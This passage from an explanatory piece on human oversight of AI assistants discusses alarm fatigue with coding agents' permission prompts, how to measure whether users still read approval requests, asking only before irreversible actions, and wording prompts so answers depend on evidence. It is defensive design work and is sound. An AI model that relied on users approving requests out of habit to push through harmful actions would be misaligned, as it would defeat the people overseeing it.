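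These methods need less discipline from users than forcing functions do, but they make some errors much easier to check than others. A user who has just looked at three marked clauses may feel that the whole contract is fine.

### When approval becomes a habit

The main objection to all these prompts is that people will get used to them. Hospital staff call this *alarm fatigue*. When monitors keep sounding for harmless reasons, people respond more slowly or switch them off. Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command, and a programmer who sees the same question all day may start to click "yes" without reading it.

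Suppose an agent asks for permission 100 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The user will see a harmful request about once every two working weeks. Reading every request for 15 seconds would take about four hours in that time. That is worthwhile if the harmful request would erase a drive, but not if it would only put a file in the wrong folder.

The approval rate alone can't show whether people still read the requests. A user who reads every request and rejects only the harmful ones will approve 99.9%, while a user who reads nothing will approve 100%. To tell the two apart, a developer would have to plant some harmful requests that the software blocks even if the user approves them.

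The experiments on forcing functions were too short to show whether people would tire of the prompts and start clicking through them. Buçinca and colleagues showed people each design for 13 questions, and Ghosh and colleagues used five tasks in a session of about an hour. Participants who considered assumptions answered questions about more steps than they had to, so they weren't just clicking through, but they knew that good feedback could earn them a bonus. A better test would be to plant errors in people's work in the first week and again after six months of daily prompts.

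People may start dismissing prompts out of habit, which is a good reason to use them sparingly. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, propose rules that depend on the stakes, such as checking independently before acting on advice with real consequences and waiting a minimum time before a high-stakes decision. They haven't tested these rules in an experiment. One advantage is that users can adopt them with any assistant, even if its developer doesn't want to add anything that slows people down.

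An agent could ask the user only before actions that can't be undone, such as permanently deleting something, sending a message or spending money. It could rename files or edit a draft without asking, as long as the software keeps the old version. With fewer requests, the user would have more attention for each one.

The wording of a prompt matters too. People can learn to answer "Are you sure?" without looking, because the answer is the same every time. A better prompt has an answer that depends on the evidence. For the budget, the software could ask how many of the four cells contain numbers, and the user would have to look at the column to see that three do.
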